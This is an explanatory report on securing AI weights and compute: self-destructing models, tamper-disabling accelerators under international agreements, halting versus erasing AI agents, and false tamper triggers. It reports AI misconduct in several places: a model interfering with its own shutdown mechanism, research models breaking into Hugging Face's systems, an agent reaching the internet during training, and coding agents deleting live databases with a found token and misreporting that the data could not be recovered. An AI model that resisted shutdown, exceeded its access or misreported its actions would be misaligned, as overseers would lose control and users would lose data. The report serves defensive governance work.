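Once a thief has a readable copy, the only protection left is whatever the developer built into the weights. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but this training is easy to undo. Gekker and colleagues report that researchers have removed such safeguards by training a model further on relatively few examples, without reducing its abilities. A thief can therefore produce and distribute a permanently unrestricted version, whereas a user who can only send requests may sometimes get the model to misbehave.

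Some researchers have tried to make "self-destructing models", whose weights lose their usefulness when someone retrains them for harm. The attempt to retrain triggers the response, which is that the model learns the harmful task slowly or gets worse at everything. This needs no sensor, battery or network link, so every copy of the model would carry the protection.

When a tampered HSM erases its only copy of a key, the intruder cannot try again, but a thief with a file of weights can keep the original and retrain copies. A failed attempt ruins one copy and wastes some time and electricity, so the protection can at best make misuse slower and more expensive.

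A useful test would therefore measure how much time and money a thief would need to retrain the model. Testers who know about the defence would try to retrain both the protected model and an ordinary one for a harmful task, using different methods and budgets. They would also check that the protected model is still good at its normal work and that customers can still adapt it for harmless purposes. If an ordinary model took one hour to retrain and a protected one took 100, the defence would stop some amateurs. But 100 hours on a few machines is a trivial expense for a state that would otherwise have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars training its own model. A defence that holds up against the methods its inventors tried could also fail against one they didn't think of, so results from a short list of attacks are weak evidence of how long the protection would last after a theft.

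Developers didn't design ordinary safeguards to survive retraining, so the ease of removing them doesn't prove that weights trained to survive it would fail too. But even weights that resisted every harmful use would keep much of their value to a thief. A rival company or government may want the model to write software or do research, which it will do for anyone who runs it. The protection wouldn't stop that thief, who has no reason to retrain the model for harm.

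## Disabling AI accelerators when they are opened

Anyone who wants to run stolen weights, or to train a model that an agreement forbids, needs accelerators. Some researchers therefore propose accelerators that permanently stop working if someone opens them. The purpose is to prevent anyone from using the chip after removing the component that enforces a rule, rather than to keep a secret.

Disabling accelerators can tolerate more failures than protecting weights can. A thief who extracts readable weights from one server out of thousands has the whole model, whereas someone who opens one accelerator without disabling it gains a single unrestricted accelerator, far too little to train a leading model. Petrie and Aarne (2025) note in *Part II: Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that stealing data might require compromising only one device, while evading a licensing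 rule might require modifying thousands or millions. A disablement mechanism that works nine times out of ten could therefore still be useful, but an equally reliable key-erasure mechanism would soon fail to protect a developer whose weights are on hundreds of servers.

### The guarantee processor

In *Interim Report*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, for agreements between states that have no referee they both trust. Each accelerator would share a secure enclosure with its memory and a second processor, now called the guarantee processor. Instructions and data would pass through this processor on their way in and out, so it could check them against agreed rules and block any that broke them. Its design would be open source, so each side could look for hidden means of surveillance or control.

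Suppose two states agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Each guarantee processor counts the operations its accelerator performs and attaches the count to any results it sends to another accelerator. Petrie and Aarne explain that the counts for different accelerators have to stay separate so that no work is counted twice. If one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back, the true total is 3,000. But if each kept only a single total, the first would add the returning 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. With separate counts, the processors can add up the work behind a model correctly and stop the training once the total reaches the limit.

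A refusal does not destroy anything, and the accelerator can immediately return to permitted work. Disabling the accelerator is meant as a response to a holder who breaks into the enclosure to disconnect the guarantee processor or feed it false measurements.

### Ways to disable a chip

Petrie and Aarne list three classes of permanent disablement:

- An electrical overload would damage the accelerator's circuits. It needs fairly simple additions and no change to the main chip, so it would suit accelerators that already exist.
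- One-way electronic switches throughout the chip would stop it from working once they changed state. Petrie and Aarne consider this highly effective, but the chip's designers would have to include the switches from the start.
- A reactive material would destroy critical parts of the chip with heat. This is a more experimental approach.

In 2024, Petrie and colleagues said they favoured methods that create no significant new safety hazard, are easy to manufacture and are hard for an adversary to disable. None of the three classes clearly meets all these conditions. Heat leaves no doubt that the chip no longer works and may also hinder anyone trying to copy its design, but it could complicate manufacturing and endanger people if poorly designed. One-way switches use ordinary manufacturing methods, but the 2024 proposal did not establish whether a well-equipped laboratory could repair them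 in large numbers. An overload circuit is easiest to add to a finished product, but Petrie and Aarne warn that added hardware may also be easier to separate from the accelerator.

A gentler method would encrypt the internal software that the accelerator needs to run, and destroy the key when someone opens the enclosure. But every accelerator of the same type needs the same software, so a readable copy leaked by one employee of the manufacturer could bring all the disabled ones back into use.

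Switches inside the chip are also hard to trust. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, points out that there is no known way to examine an advanced chip's tens of billions of transistors without destroying the chip. A state could take apart a sample, but it could not confirm that the remaining chips were identical. It would have to trust the manufacturer that its rival's chips contained working switches, and that only tampering could trigger the switches in its own chips. Harack and colleagues think states would more easily agree on hardware outside the chip, because both sides could inspect it.

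### The argument for going beyond a seal

Petrie and Aarne accept that a tamper-evident enclosure is enough if misuse can go unaddressed until an inspector discovers it. But some commitments concern what accelerators will do in the future, including after their holder has stopped cooperating. Petrie and Aarne consider such a commitment credible only if opening the enclosure disables the accelerator. Otherwise the holder could promise to obey a limit and later remove the guarantee processor.

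How soon tampering must be detected depends on how quickly the misuse does harm. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 accelerators, according to Petrie and Aarne. If inspectors came every three months, a state could open its accelerators after one visit and finish a training run of that length before the next. Regular signals from each enclosure would shorten the delay in detection. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator could frequently report that nothing is wrong, and that someone would investigate any that stopped reporting.

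Inspection is much better at finding large-scale cheating than small-scale cheating. Suppose a state holds 100,000 accelerators with seals that always reveal an opening, and an inspector checks 300 at random. If the state has opened 1,000 of them, the inspector has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If it has opened ten, the chance is about 3%. Inspection is therefore acceptable for enforcing a limit on training, since a state could do little training with ten accelerators, but it would be a poor way to protect weights.

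Signed records can support a state's claim that it trained a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, but no record can show that the state will keep a promise never to train a larger one. A seal offers little protection against a government that openly leaves the agreement, expels the inspectors and doesn't care what they would have found.

Such a promise can be credible without disablement. States already make promises about the future while keeping the physical ability to break them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, works with the consent of member states and cannot shut down their facilities remotely. Governments in that system are restrained partly by how they expect others to respond. States could also place some of the accelerators in a neutral country, where a government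 leaving the agreement could not simply seize them.

Petrie and colleagues reply that preventing violations on the chip would be especially valuable if AI became so powerful that a single violation did irreversible harm or left other states unable to punish the violator. Sanctions that take a year to work are little help if the forbidden model is ready in two months. Disablement therefore adds the most when a violator would benefit before other states could respond. For slower threats, it mainly duplicates what inspectors and diplomats can do.

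### What a state could break

Disabling accelerators when they are opened can hold a state to its promise only if the state can't circumvent the mechanism. The 2024 proposal called for accelerators that would resist tampering even by states. Petrie and colleagues wrote that year that, judging by public research, the best enclosures were very difficult to circumvent, but that it was "unclear" whether states could do it. By April 2025, Petrie and Aarne had concluded that state attackers "can likely compromise the best current secure enclosures".

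They made this change even though, by their account, nobody has publicly broken the top-rated products from IBM and Private Machines. The only break they mention is of an older IBM coprocessor. The 2025 view is still the more reasonable starting point, because manufacturers publish little about these enclosures and states have far greater resources than the researchers who publish attacks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which grew out of an August 2024 workshop, also lists protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, as an open challenge.

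In both years, the authors said they did not know what it would cost to defeat each additional enclosure. For disablement, that cost matters more than whether a state can defeat one enclosure. Suppose a state spends $50 million developing a method and then $1,000 on each of 100,000 accelerators. The total is $150 million, or $1,500 per accelerator, which a determined government would pay. If each accelerator instead took $100,000 of specialist work, the total would exceed $10 billion, and buying or making unrestricted chips might be cheaper. Even a method that ruined half the accelerators would leave the state with 50,000.

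Ansari expects physical attacks to stay expensive. He argues that even a state with the best laboratories could not economically modify thousands of chips one by one, and he considers a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture the more serious danger. Petrie and Aarne are less sure that physical attacks would be hard to scale. They describe a state assigning thousands of experts to find an attack that works, then setting up a systematic process to repeat it. Both positions will remain guesses until someone attacks many copies of a finished device and counts how many still work afterwards.

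### The case for tamper evidence

Ansari proposes a less demanding standard. Protection should make cheating cost companies and well-funded criminal groups more than compliance, and a state that attacks its own chips should leave evidence that others can find later. He compares this to the IAEA's work, which combines nuclear material accounting with inspections, remote surveillance and environmental sampling. Inspectors can already check data centres, but this takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous coverage.

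Harack and colleagues add that tamper-evident measures have a political advantage, because most would not affect the inspected state's own security. A camera or vibration sensor can show that someone has approached a rack without revealing what the accelerators are computing. Inspectors would work intensively when a site first joined the agreement. After that, they would return at random, when the other side demanded a visit, or when the operator wanted to replace or rearrange equipment.

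A false alarm from a seal also leads only to an inspection, which matters because AI chips often develop faults or stop working. Harack and colleagues warn that losing contact with a chip is therefore not reliable evidence of tampering.

However, this case assumes that the inspected state wants to avoid being caught. Ansari himself considers off-switches inside chips a strong fit for a multilateral treaty. Harack and colleagues also mention disablement for data centres where the parties could not tolerate stolen hardware continuing to work. They compare it to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of many nuclear weapons. Seals seem sufficient for an agreement whose members expect to stay in it, but disablement would help protect the others if one left.

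Even Petrie and Aarne, in their roadmap for an outside research effort costing $10 million to $100 million, would start with a tamper-evident enclosure that could be in use within one to three years. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take two to ten person-years. An enclosure that could withstand an openly hostile state might become a separate project, and they suggest that governments with classified knowledge may be better able to judge whether it is feasible.

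### Heat, cables and repairs

Unlike a card that protects a bank's keys, an AI accelerator produces a lot of heat, needs many connections and cannot just be thrown away when it fails.

Nvidia's B200 accelerator gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small room heater. If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, that heat has to pass through the wall. Petrie and colleagues calculated in 2024 that a 700-watt chip behind two centimetres of solid copper would be 42 °C hotter than the wall's outer surface, so it would reach 62 °C if that surface were kept at 20 °C. With the surface at the same temperature, a 1,200-watt chip of the same size would reach about 93 °C, which is above the temperature at which IBM's card erases its secrets. Behind a two-millimetre wall, the 1,200-watt chip would be only about 7 °C hotter than the surface, but there would be less material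 to hold sensors or slow down a drill.

The wall could instead enclose the cooler too, but then air or liquid has to cross it. Air cooling needs openings, which an intruder could try to reach through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling the openings with a metal-coated foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path inside. For liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through the wall, or a closed loop inside could transfer its heat to a second loop outside. The sensors would also have to tolerate temperature changes as the accelerator's workload varies, or ordinary work might trigger them.

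The cables are a problem because accelerators work in groups. An Nvidia H100, from the generation before the B200, can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring accelerators. If each accelerator has its own enclosure, the cables must pass through the wall without giving an intruder a way in, and the processors inside must encrypt the data so that nobody can read or alter it on the cable.

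Repairs may be the hardest of the three to reconcile with a sealed enclosure. Over 54 days of training its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, Meta counted 466 interruptions, or more than eight a day, and attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Many such faults need only a restart. But technicians in a large data centre open machines routinely, and Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure once it is closed.

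### A chip, a board, a rack or a building

Designers can ease some of these problems by changing how much they put inside the wall. A larger enclosure leaves less traffic to encrypt. Petrie and Aarne made rough estimates for an H100:

- Encrypting everything that moves between the processor and its memory would take the equivalent of 11% of the chip's computing power.
- Encrypting only the traffic between neighbouring accelerators would take about 3%.
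- Encrypting only the slower connection to the rest of the data centre would take about 0.5%.

An enclosure around a whole rack would keep most of the fast traffic inside and come close to the lowest figure. Larger enclosures are also quicker to design because they don't have to fit tightly around one model of chip.

The drawback is that one failed accelerator can affect the whole enclosure. If each accelerator has a 5% chance per year of failing in a way that needs a technician, an enclosure with one accelerator would have a 95% chance of going a year without needing one. A rack with 72 would have about a 2.5% chance.

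The operator could leave dead accelerators in place and install spares at the start. At the same failure rate, a rack sealed for four years would need about 88 accelerators to finish with 72 working, an increase of more than 20%. Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that an extra cost of 1% to 2% would be acceptable in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with strong high-level support. If only 1% failed each year, three spares would be enough. How well the system tolerates dead accelerators also depends on its network. Nvidia's 72-accelerator rack connects its accelerators through central switches and can work around a missing one fairly easily, while Google links its accelerators in a grid, where a gap disrupts the routes between the others.

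A large enclosure is also a better target, because an intruder who defeats it gains access to every accelerator inside, and its larger surface can have more flaws.

| Boundary | Main advantage | Main difficulty | When an accelerator fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | An intruder needs advanced laboratory tools to reach the circuits | The manufacturer has to design it in, years ahead | The operator replaces the chip |
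| Board with one accelerator | Breaking one enclosure yields one accelerator | Heat and fast cables must cross every wall | The operator swaps the whole unit |
| Rack | Most fast traffic stays inside | One break yields dozens of accelerators | Spares take over, or someone opens the rack |
| Building | Guards, cameras and walls already exist | Many people and deliveries go in and out | Technicians repair it, possibly under supervision |

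Harack and colleagues favour looking at pods, groups of dozens to hundreds of accelerators that work together on one model, because training and answering users both happen at that scale. An inspector from the other side would have to watch each repair, and they say nobody has yet worked out how much this would slow a data centre down. They also describe an idea they call highly speculative, a data centre in a shipping container that a state could move to a secret location after both sides had checked its contents. A broken machine would have to wait or go back to the checking site.

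The best enclosure size also depends on the response to tampering. A building is a reasonable boundary for cameras and seals, but a poor one for disablement, because one intruder at the door could cause the loss of every accelerator inside. Disablement works best around a single accelerator, where a mistake disables only one unit and the operator can still swap it, although heat and cables cause the most trouble at that size. Designers could also put individually protected accelerators inside a watched building, so that an intruder would need to get specialist tools past the guards before starting on the first enclosure.

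### Prototypes

The published prototypes demonstrate parts of the idea, but not the protection against tampering. In August 2024, Petrie and colleagues reported an effort to build a proof of concept from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and said it would not meet all the security requirements. The following year, Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use in detail. These measurements can help identify the kind of work a chip is doing, but cannot stop that work.

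Ansari wrote in April 2026 that nobody had fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack. The same was true of a related design by Petrie that spreads thousands of small off-switches across the chip, each of which needs regular authorisation. According to Ansari, the off-switches back each other up but have no protective wall around them, while a flexHEG has a wall but depends on a single guarantee processor. He classed both as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but lacking working prototypes. His survey covers published work, so chip companies or intelligence agencies may have got further in private.

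Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEGs ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a wave of new data centres, but their estimates suggest a later date for a version built into the accelerator. They allow one to four years for manufacturers to add the hardware to all leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older accelerators stop being useful for training the most advanced models. If manufacturers had started in April 2026, unrestricted accelerators would remain useful for such training until between 2030 and 2034. Equipment added to existing accelerators could be ready sooner, but a state could keep some of its older accelerators out of the programme unless the other parties knew how many it had.

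## Halting, revoking and erasing AI agents

Disabling an accelerator stops whatever model was running on it, but the same model can run on another accelerator elsewhere. This makes it hard to say what destroying an AI agent would mean. An agent is a model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands or changing files, with little supervision between steps. Its owner could destroy any of these parts:

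- The weights, which one agent usually shares with many others.
- The running process, a program that repeatedly sends the model its instructions and the results so far, then carries out the actions the model chooses.
- The saved memory, such as notes and logs that the process reads when it next starts.
- The credentials, such as passwords and access tokens (strings of characters that a service accepts in place of a password).
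- Any copies of these on other machines.

### An agent in a company's cloud accounts

Suppose a company asks an agent to find and remove unused storage in its cloud accounts. The agent's process runs on the company's server and saves its notes there. It sends requests over the internet to the AI developer's servers, which hold the model weights. Partway through, an employee notices that the agent is deleting files the company needs.

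The employee can stop the process almost immediately, and it will send no further commands. The cloud provider may still carry out commands it has already accepted, and any scheduled job the agent set up will keep running. The notes and credentials are still on the server, so anyone with access to it can restart the agent where it left off.

An administrator can also revoke the access token. The cloud provider will then refuse every request that uses it, even from another copy of the process that nobody knew about. But the administrator can revoke only the tokens they know of, and an agent that has found a different token on the server could continue with that one.

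The company cannot erase the weights, because the developer holds them. If the developer erased them, every other customer's agents would stop too, including those working properly. Even then, the company's access token would still be valid, and someone could connect the same process to another developer's model, which could read the notes and carry on deleting files.

Of these three actions, only erasing the weights is irreversible. The employee can restart the process and the administrator can issue a new token, but a developer that erases its last copy of the weights has to train the model again. Deleting the agent's notes can also be permanent, but the company would lose much less, though the notes may be its best evidence of what the agent did.

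### OpenAI's halt system

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company controls its most advanced models from training to public release. During research, OpenAI cannot yet count on a model to behave as intended, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It has also built Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job.

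凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the software running the model checks whether a job still has permission each time the job requests more output. To halt a job, a monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room, which marks the job as terminated, and the software refuses the job's next request. Halting can take up to 35 seconds because recent permission checks are stored temporarily, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program, because the software that runs the model does the check.

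If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. This works like a heartbeat trigger with a mild response, since an outage delays researchers but doesn't destroy any weights.

Halting an agent leaves its weights in storage, its notes on disk and its credentials working unless someone revokes them. An authorised person can let the work resume, as OpenAI has done more than once. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model took unwanted actions, then restored limited access with closer monitoring. In July 2026, in a separate case, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused a broad class of research jobs, then examined them individually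 to decide which could safely resume, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

To destroy the model instead, OpenAI would have had to destroy the keys to every encrypted copy, erase any readable files and clear the accelerators' memory. Nobody could then have resumed the jobs, including the safety and alignment work that OpenAI chose to move to more secure environments first.

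An operator can also halt a single job without affecting other users of the same model, whereas erasing the weights would stop them all. A single job can involve many agents. OpenAI once combined 10,000 of them to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report.

People can order a halt on weak evidence because they can undo it. The procedure OpenAI published in August gives staff 30 minutes to investigate when the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show that the alarm is false. This rule is sensible for a pause, but if it applied to erasure, staff would have to permanently destroy a model whenever they couldn't disprove an alarm within 30 minutes.

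Deciding to halt an AI agent can take far longer than halting it. On 20 September, an agent in training gained limited access to the internet and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the job for another two and a half hours. A 35-second halt is about 0.4% as long as that delay, so making it instant would have achieved very little without a faster decision. Automated monitors can already pause some jobs without waiting for a person, but OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as generating the output it checks.

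### The case for erasing a halted model

A halted model is safe only while its owner keeps it halted and guarded. New managers might restart it to catch up with a competitor, or an intruder might restart it from a stolen administrator's account. A thief could copy the weights and run them elsewhere without Control Room's permission. Agents have also sometimes interfered with safeguards, including a shutdown mechanism in tests described in Macao News' *ChatGPT's latest model refused an order to shut itself down* (2025). Destroying every copy of the weights would remove all of these risks for that model.

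Even so, OpenAI's published commitment for its highest risk level is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, as Fortune (2026) reported. Because the halt is conditional, the model could still be used later, which is partly why this approach appeals to the developer and worries anyone who thinks the model should never run again.

The main objection to erasure is that it reaches only the copies the owner controls. The weights may also be on a partner's servers or a researcher's laptop. If a thief already has a copy, erasing the originals leaves only the thief with the model, and the developer can no longer study its own copy to work out what the stolen one can do. Erasure may also have only a temporary effect, because a developer that keeps its training data and code can train a similar model later.

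The owner could instead encrypt the halted model's weights, erase every readable copy and split the key among people at different sites, as banks do with the keys for their hardware security modules. Neither a thief who reached the storage nor any single manager could then run the model. This is usually better than erasure, because the owner can still correct a mistake. It doesn't help if all the key holders agree to restart a dangerous model, or if someone forces enough of them to cooperate. Permanent erasure makes the most sense when the owner is sure nobody should ever run the model again and has good reason to think no other copies exist. It is hard to rule out other copies of a model that has been in service.

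### When the agent controls a robot or a drone

A research job can stop at any moment without hurting anyone, but a drone in the air cannot. If a model in a data centre is steering the drone, halting the model has much the same effect as losing the radio link. Operators of uncrewed aircraft plan for a lost link by programming the aircraft's response before take-off. There are four basic responses:

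| Response | What the aircraft does | When it is suitable | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Follows its planned route | The interruption is likely to be short | An error in the plan goes uncorrected |
| Return | Flies back to its launch point, often after climbing to a set height | It has enough power and working navigation | It meets an obstacle or a headwind, or the launch point has moved |
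| Land | Comes down nearby, ideally at a site chosen in advance | It has too little power to return | It lands on a road, on water or within an enemy's reach |
| Terminate | Cuts its engines or otherwise forces itself down at once | It is about to leave its permitted area and nothing else has worked | It hits whatever is below |

Designers can combine these responses in sequence. A drone might continue for 30 seconds in case the link returns, then head for home, and land early if its battery runs low. At 15 metres a second, it would travel 450 metres before turning back, which is fine over farmland but could be too far beside an airport.

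Termination can kill people nearby because the aircraft falls uncontrolled. Without air resistance, a ten-kilogram drone falling from 120 metres would hit the ground at about 175 kilometres an hour, with nearly 12 kilojoules of energy. That is as much energy as a one-tonne car has at about 17 kilometres an hour, concentrated on a much smaller area. A parachute would soften the impact, but it adds weight and needs enough height to open. Termination also doesn't reliably destroy the model weights on board, since a storage chip can survive the crash.

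Robots on the ground can usually brake, but a robot lifting a hospital patient has to lower the patient first, and a driverless car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway puts its passengers at risk. The fallback should therefore run on a simple controller that works without the model. If the machine is also meant to erase its weights, it should do so only once it is safely at rest, unless the controller can bring it to rest without them.

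### Agents that delete the wrong data

Agents have also destroyed data that their users wanted to keep. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from the software company Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that this happened during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent changes to live systems, but the agent evidently could still make them. The agent's replies wrongly indicated that Lemkin could not restore the earlier version, but he recovered the data himself.

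Replit's chief executive announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones, better tools for undoing changes, and work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to NDTV, he also said users could restore a backup with one click.

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a startup, in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, so a single command wiped both. Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of Railway, the cloud provider, said the agent had found a long-lived access token on disk and used it to send the command to Railway's programming interface. The deletion took effect at once, whereas a customer who deleted the volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it. Railway later recovered the data and applied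 the 48-hour delay to all deletions.

A halt order would have come too late for PocketOS and would have saved only part of the data in another case, which *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that September. In that case, a coding agent deleted about 48,000 files in 103 seconds, although it had been told to change only a test copy. At that average rate, it would have deleted about 16,000 files before a 35-second halt took effect, even if someone had ordered the halt at the first deletion.

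The owner therefore needs protection in place before the agent makes a mistake. In November 2026, an agent asked to renumber pages deleted a law professor's syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Cross (2026) writes in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* that the professor got them back only because Dropbox kept earlier versions where the agent could not reach them. News reports like these show that a clear instruction is not a dependable safeguard, but not how often agents delete the wrong data, because jobs that go well aren't reported.

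This is a strong argument against letting an agent erase model weights on its own judgment. Delayed deletion would limit the damage from a mistake, but it would also give a thief who seized the server 48 hours to recover the weights. A developer can avoid this conflict by limiting agents and automated monitors to reversible actions, such as halting a job, revoking a token or locking a server. It can reserve immediate erasure for a hardware sensor with a narrow trigger, or for several people acting together. An intruder who took over an agent would then be unable to erase anything permanently. The developer must also keep the erasure credentials off every machine that an agent can read, since the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had meant to give it.

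## False triggers

Letting only a hardware sensor trigger immediate erasure keeps that power away from AI agents, but sensor readings can also be wrong. A false trigger occurs when a fault, the environment or human error sets off the destruction without an attack, while a missed trigger is a failure to destroy anything during an attack.

Designers can usually reduce false triggers only by missing more real attacks, and vice versa. Drilling into a server's case makes it vibrate, but so does a technician sliding a heavy machine into the next slot. A vibration sensor with a low alarm threshold will detect a thief who drills slowly, but some technicians will also set it off. Raising the threshold prevents those false triggers but lets the slow drilling go undetected. Reducing both errors requires a better sensor, one whose readings for drilling and ordinary work overlap less.

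The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. An army whose unexploded munitions endanger civilians worries mostly about missed triggers, while a bank with a hardware security module (HSM) in a guarded room may lose more from false ones.

### Batteries, cold and static electricity

IBM (2021) warns in the installation manual for its 4769 card that an accident can set off the tamper sensors, with the same permanent result as an attack. The manuals for Thales' Luna modules describe several other ways a tamper response can occur without an attack.

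| Module | What the module detects | What may really have happened | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4769 | Loss of battery power | Nobody replaced an old battery, or someone removed it | The card and its keys |
| IBM 4769 | Extreme temperature | The parcel spent a night in a freezing depot | The card and its keys |
| Luna | Loss of battery power | The same neglect or mistake | The keys, until the owner restores a backup |
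| Luna | A signal on the input that orders erasure | Static electricity, a short circuit or a loose wire | The keys, until the owner restores a backup |
| Luna, default settings | Removal of the card | A technician moved it to another server | Service, until an officer clears the alarm |

Owners can prevent most battery accidents by acting on low-voltage warnings. IBM's card warns below 2.75 volts and treats the batteries as dead below 2.0. According to Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes*, a Luna module also warns below 2.75 volts but halts below 2.5. These warnings help only if someone is monitoring the module, and nobody reads the log of a spare in storage.

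The safety margin is smaller during shipping. IBM's limits for a card in transit are −34 °C and 60 °C, and the card erases itself below about −38 °C. A parcel left outdoors in a far northern winter could get that cold. IBM also tells installers of an older card, the 4764, not to let its circuits touch any conductive surface or tool, because batteries power the card even outside a computer.

Luna cards have two exposed pins that an owner can connect to an external switch to trigger erasure. Thales' *Verifying the Integrity of Your Shipment* explains that static electricity from careless handling can have the same effect as the switch. Since 2026, Thales has covered the pins with silicone and protective plugs. It strongly recommends that owners who don't use this input disable it, but changing the setting is destructive, so they need to back up their keys first.

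Movement is harder to assess as a false trigger. The data sheet for the payShield 10K, a payment HSM from Thales (2023), lists motion among its alarm triggers and states that sensitive data is erased immediately after any tamper attack. It does not make clear whether movement alone erases the keys, so a bank should find out before moving the unit. Thales does not normally specify how much vibration its Luna modules can tolerate in operation, because it expects customers to install them in an office or data centre. A designer who put similar sensors in a drone, or in a data centre built into a shipping container, could not make that assumption.

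These manuals establish what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### A stray command and a missing signal

Investigators have published much more about accidents with flight termination, in which a range deliberately brings down an aircraft or rocket that might endanger people.

On 29 March 1999, the US Air Force was testing a Global Hawk, a large uncrewed surveillance aircraft, over the China Lake range in California. More than 100 miles away, a team at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada was preparing for a later Global Hawk exercise and transmitted the termination command as a test. The aircraft over China Lake was flying high enough to receive the command. According to Thompson's *The Pentagon Capers*, the aircraft shut down its engine, erased classified data and set its flaps for a fatal dive.

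The aircraft was flying normally and nobody intended to destroy it, but it had detected a valid command and responded "exactly as designed", according to RAND's *Innovative Development*. The Air Force lost an aircraft and payload worth an estimated $45 million, including the programme's only integrated set of sensors. Without them, it could not finish testing the optical and infrared camera in that phase.

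The ranges' procedures did not account for high-altitude aircraft, which can receive signals from more than one training area. Flight International reported that teams had to coordinate radio frequencies only within their own area, and Nellis was in a different area from the flight. RAND adds that no one, on board or on the ground, could have disregarded the command.

The Air Force Center for Systems Engineering's *Global Hawk Systems Engineering Case Study* explains that the receiver that picked up the command belonged to an independent termination system, which the aircraft carried in addition to its own internal one. This was the last flight scheduled with the independent system. The Air Force then removed it permanently, and test flights resumed seven weeks later.

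NASA's *Inadvertent Activation of a Flight Termination System on an Army Owned Missile* (2001) records a second accident in November 2001, when someone inadvertently destroyed an Army-owned missile about 55 seconds into its flight. NASA names both losses among the reasons for developing an improved termination system and looking into encrypted commands. Encryption lets an aircraft reject signals from any station that doesn't have its key, but it would not help if a team with the right key sent a test command at the wrong time.

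In May 2017, a contractor's ground equipment temporarily lost contact with Rocket Lab's first Electron rocket four minutes into its flight, at an altitude of 224 kilometres. Range safety officials followed their standard procedure and ended the flight, according to the company statement in NASA Watch's *Rocket Lab Completes Post-Flight Analysis*. The Los Angeles Times' *Ground equipment problem marred Rocket Lab test flight in May, review says* (2017) explains that termination meant shutting down the engines. Encryption would not have saved this rocket either, because nobody sent it a mistaken command.

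The officials had detected a loss of data. Data from Rocket Lab's own receiving equipment confirmed that the rocket was on course for orbit. In a statement that SpaceNews published, Rocket Lab traced the data loss to misconfigured ground equipment. The company lost the rocket and its chance of reaching orbit on that flight.

This was in effect a heartbeat trigger with people in the loop, but the people didn't help because their procedure required them to treat a loss of contact as danger. A rule that required both the contractor's equipment and Rocket Lab's to lose contact would have spared the Electron. The same rule could delay the response if a rocket really went off course while only one set of equipment was working.

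Range officials accept such losses because a missed trigger could kill people on the ground. According to NASA, the US Space Force's range doesn't require in-flight monitoring of the safeguards against accidental termination, because this wouldn't endanger the public or the ground crew. Those safeguards matter far more when astronauts are on board.

AI chips under an international agreement would create a similar conflict of interest. The holder pays for every chip destroyed by mistake, while the other parties bear much of the harm from a missed trigger. The other parties would probably want more sensitive sensors than the holder does, so the agreement would have to settle the trigger threshold and perhaps who pays for false triggers.

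### A fleet of 100,000 accelerators

Suppose a hypothetical company has 100,000 accelerators, each in its own enclosure that destroys it when sensors detect tampering. If each enclosure has a 0.1% chance of a false trigger per year, the company loses about 100 accelerators a year to false triggers. If there is also one real attack a year and the sensors detect 99% of attacks, the company can expect 0.99 genuine triggers a year, which is about 1% of all triggers.

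That alone doesn't make the mechanism a bad bargain. Let *A* be the cost of a successful attack and *D* the cost of one needless destruction. The mechanism prevents an expected loss of 0.99 × *A* a year and causes a loss of 100 × *D*. It pays if 0.99 × *A* is greater than 100 × *D*, which means that a successful attack must cost about 101 times as much as a needless destruction. (This leaves out the cost of the attacked accelerator, which the owner might lose anyway.)

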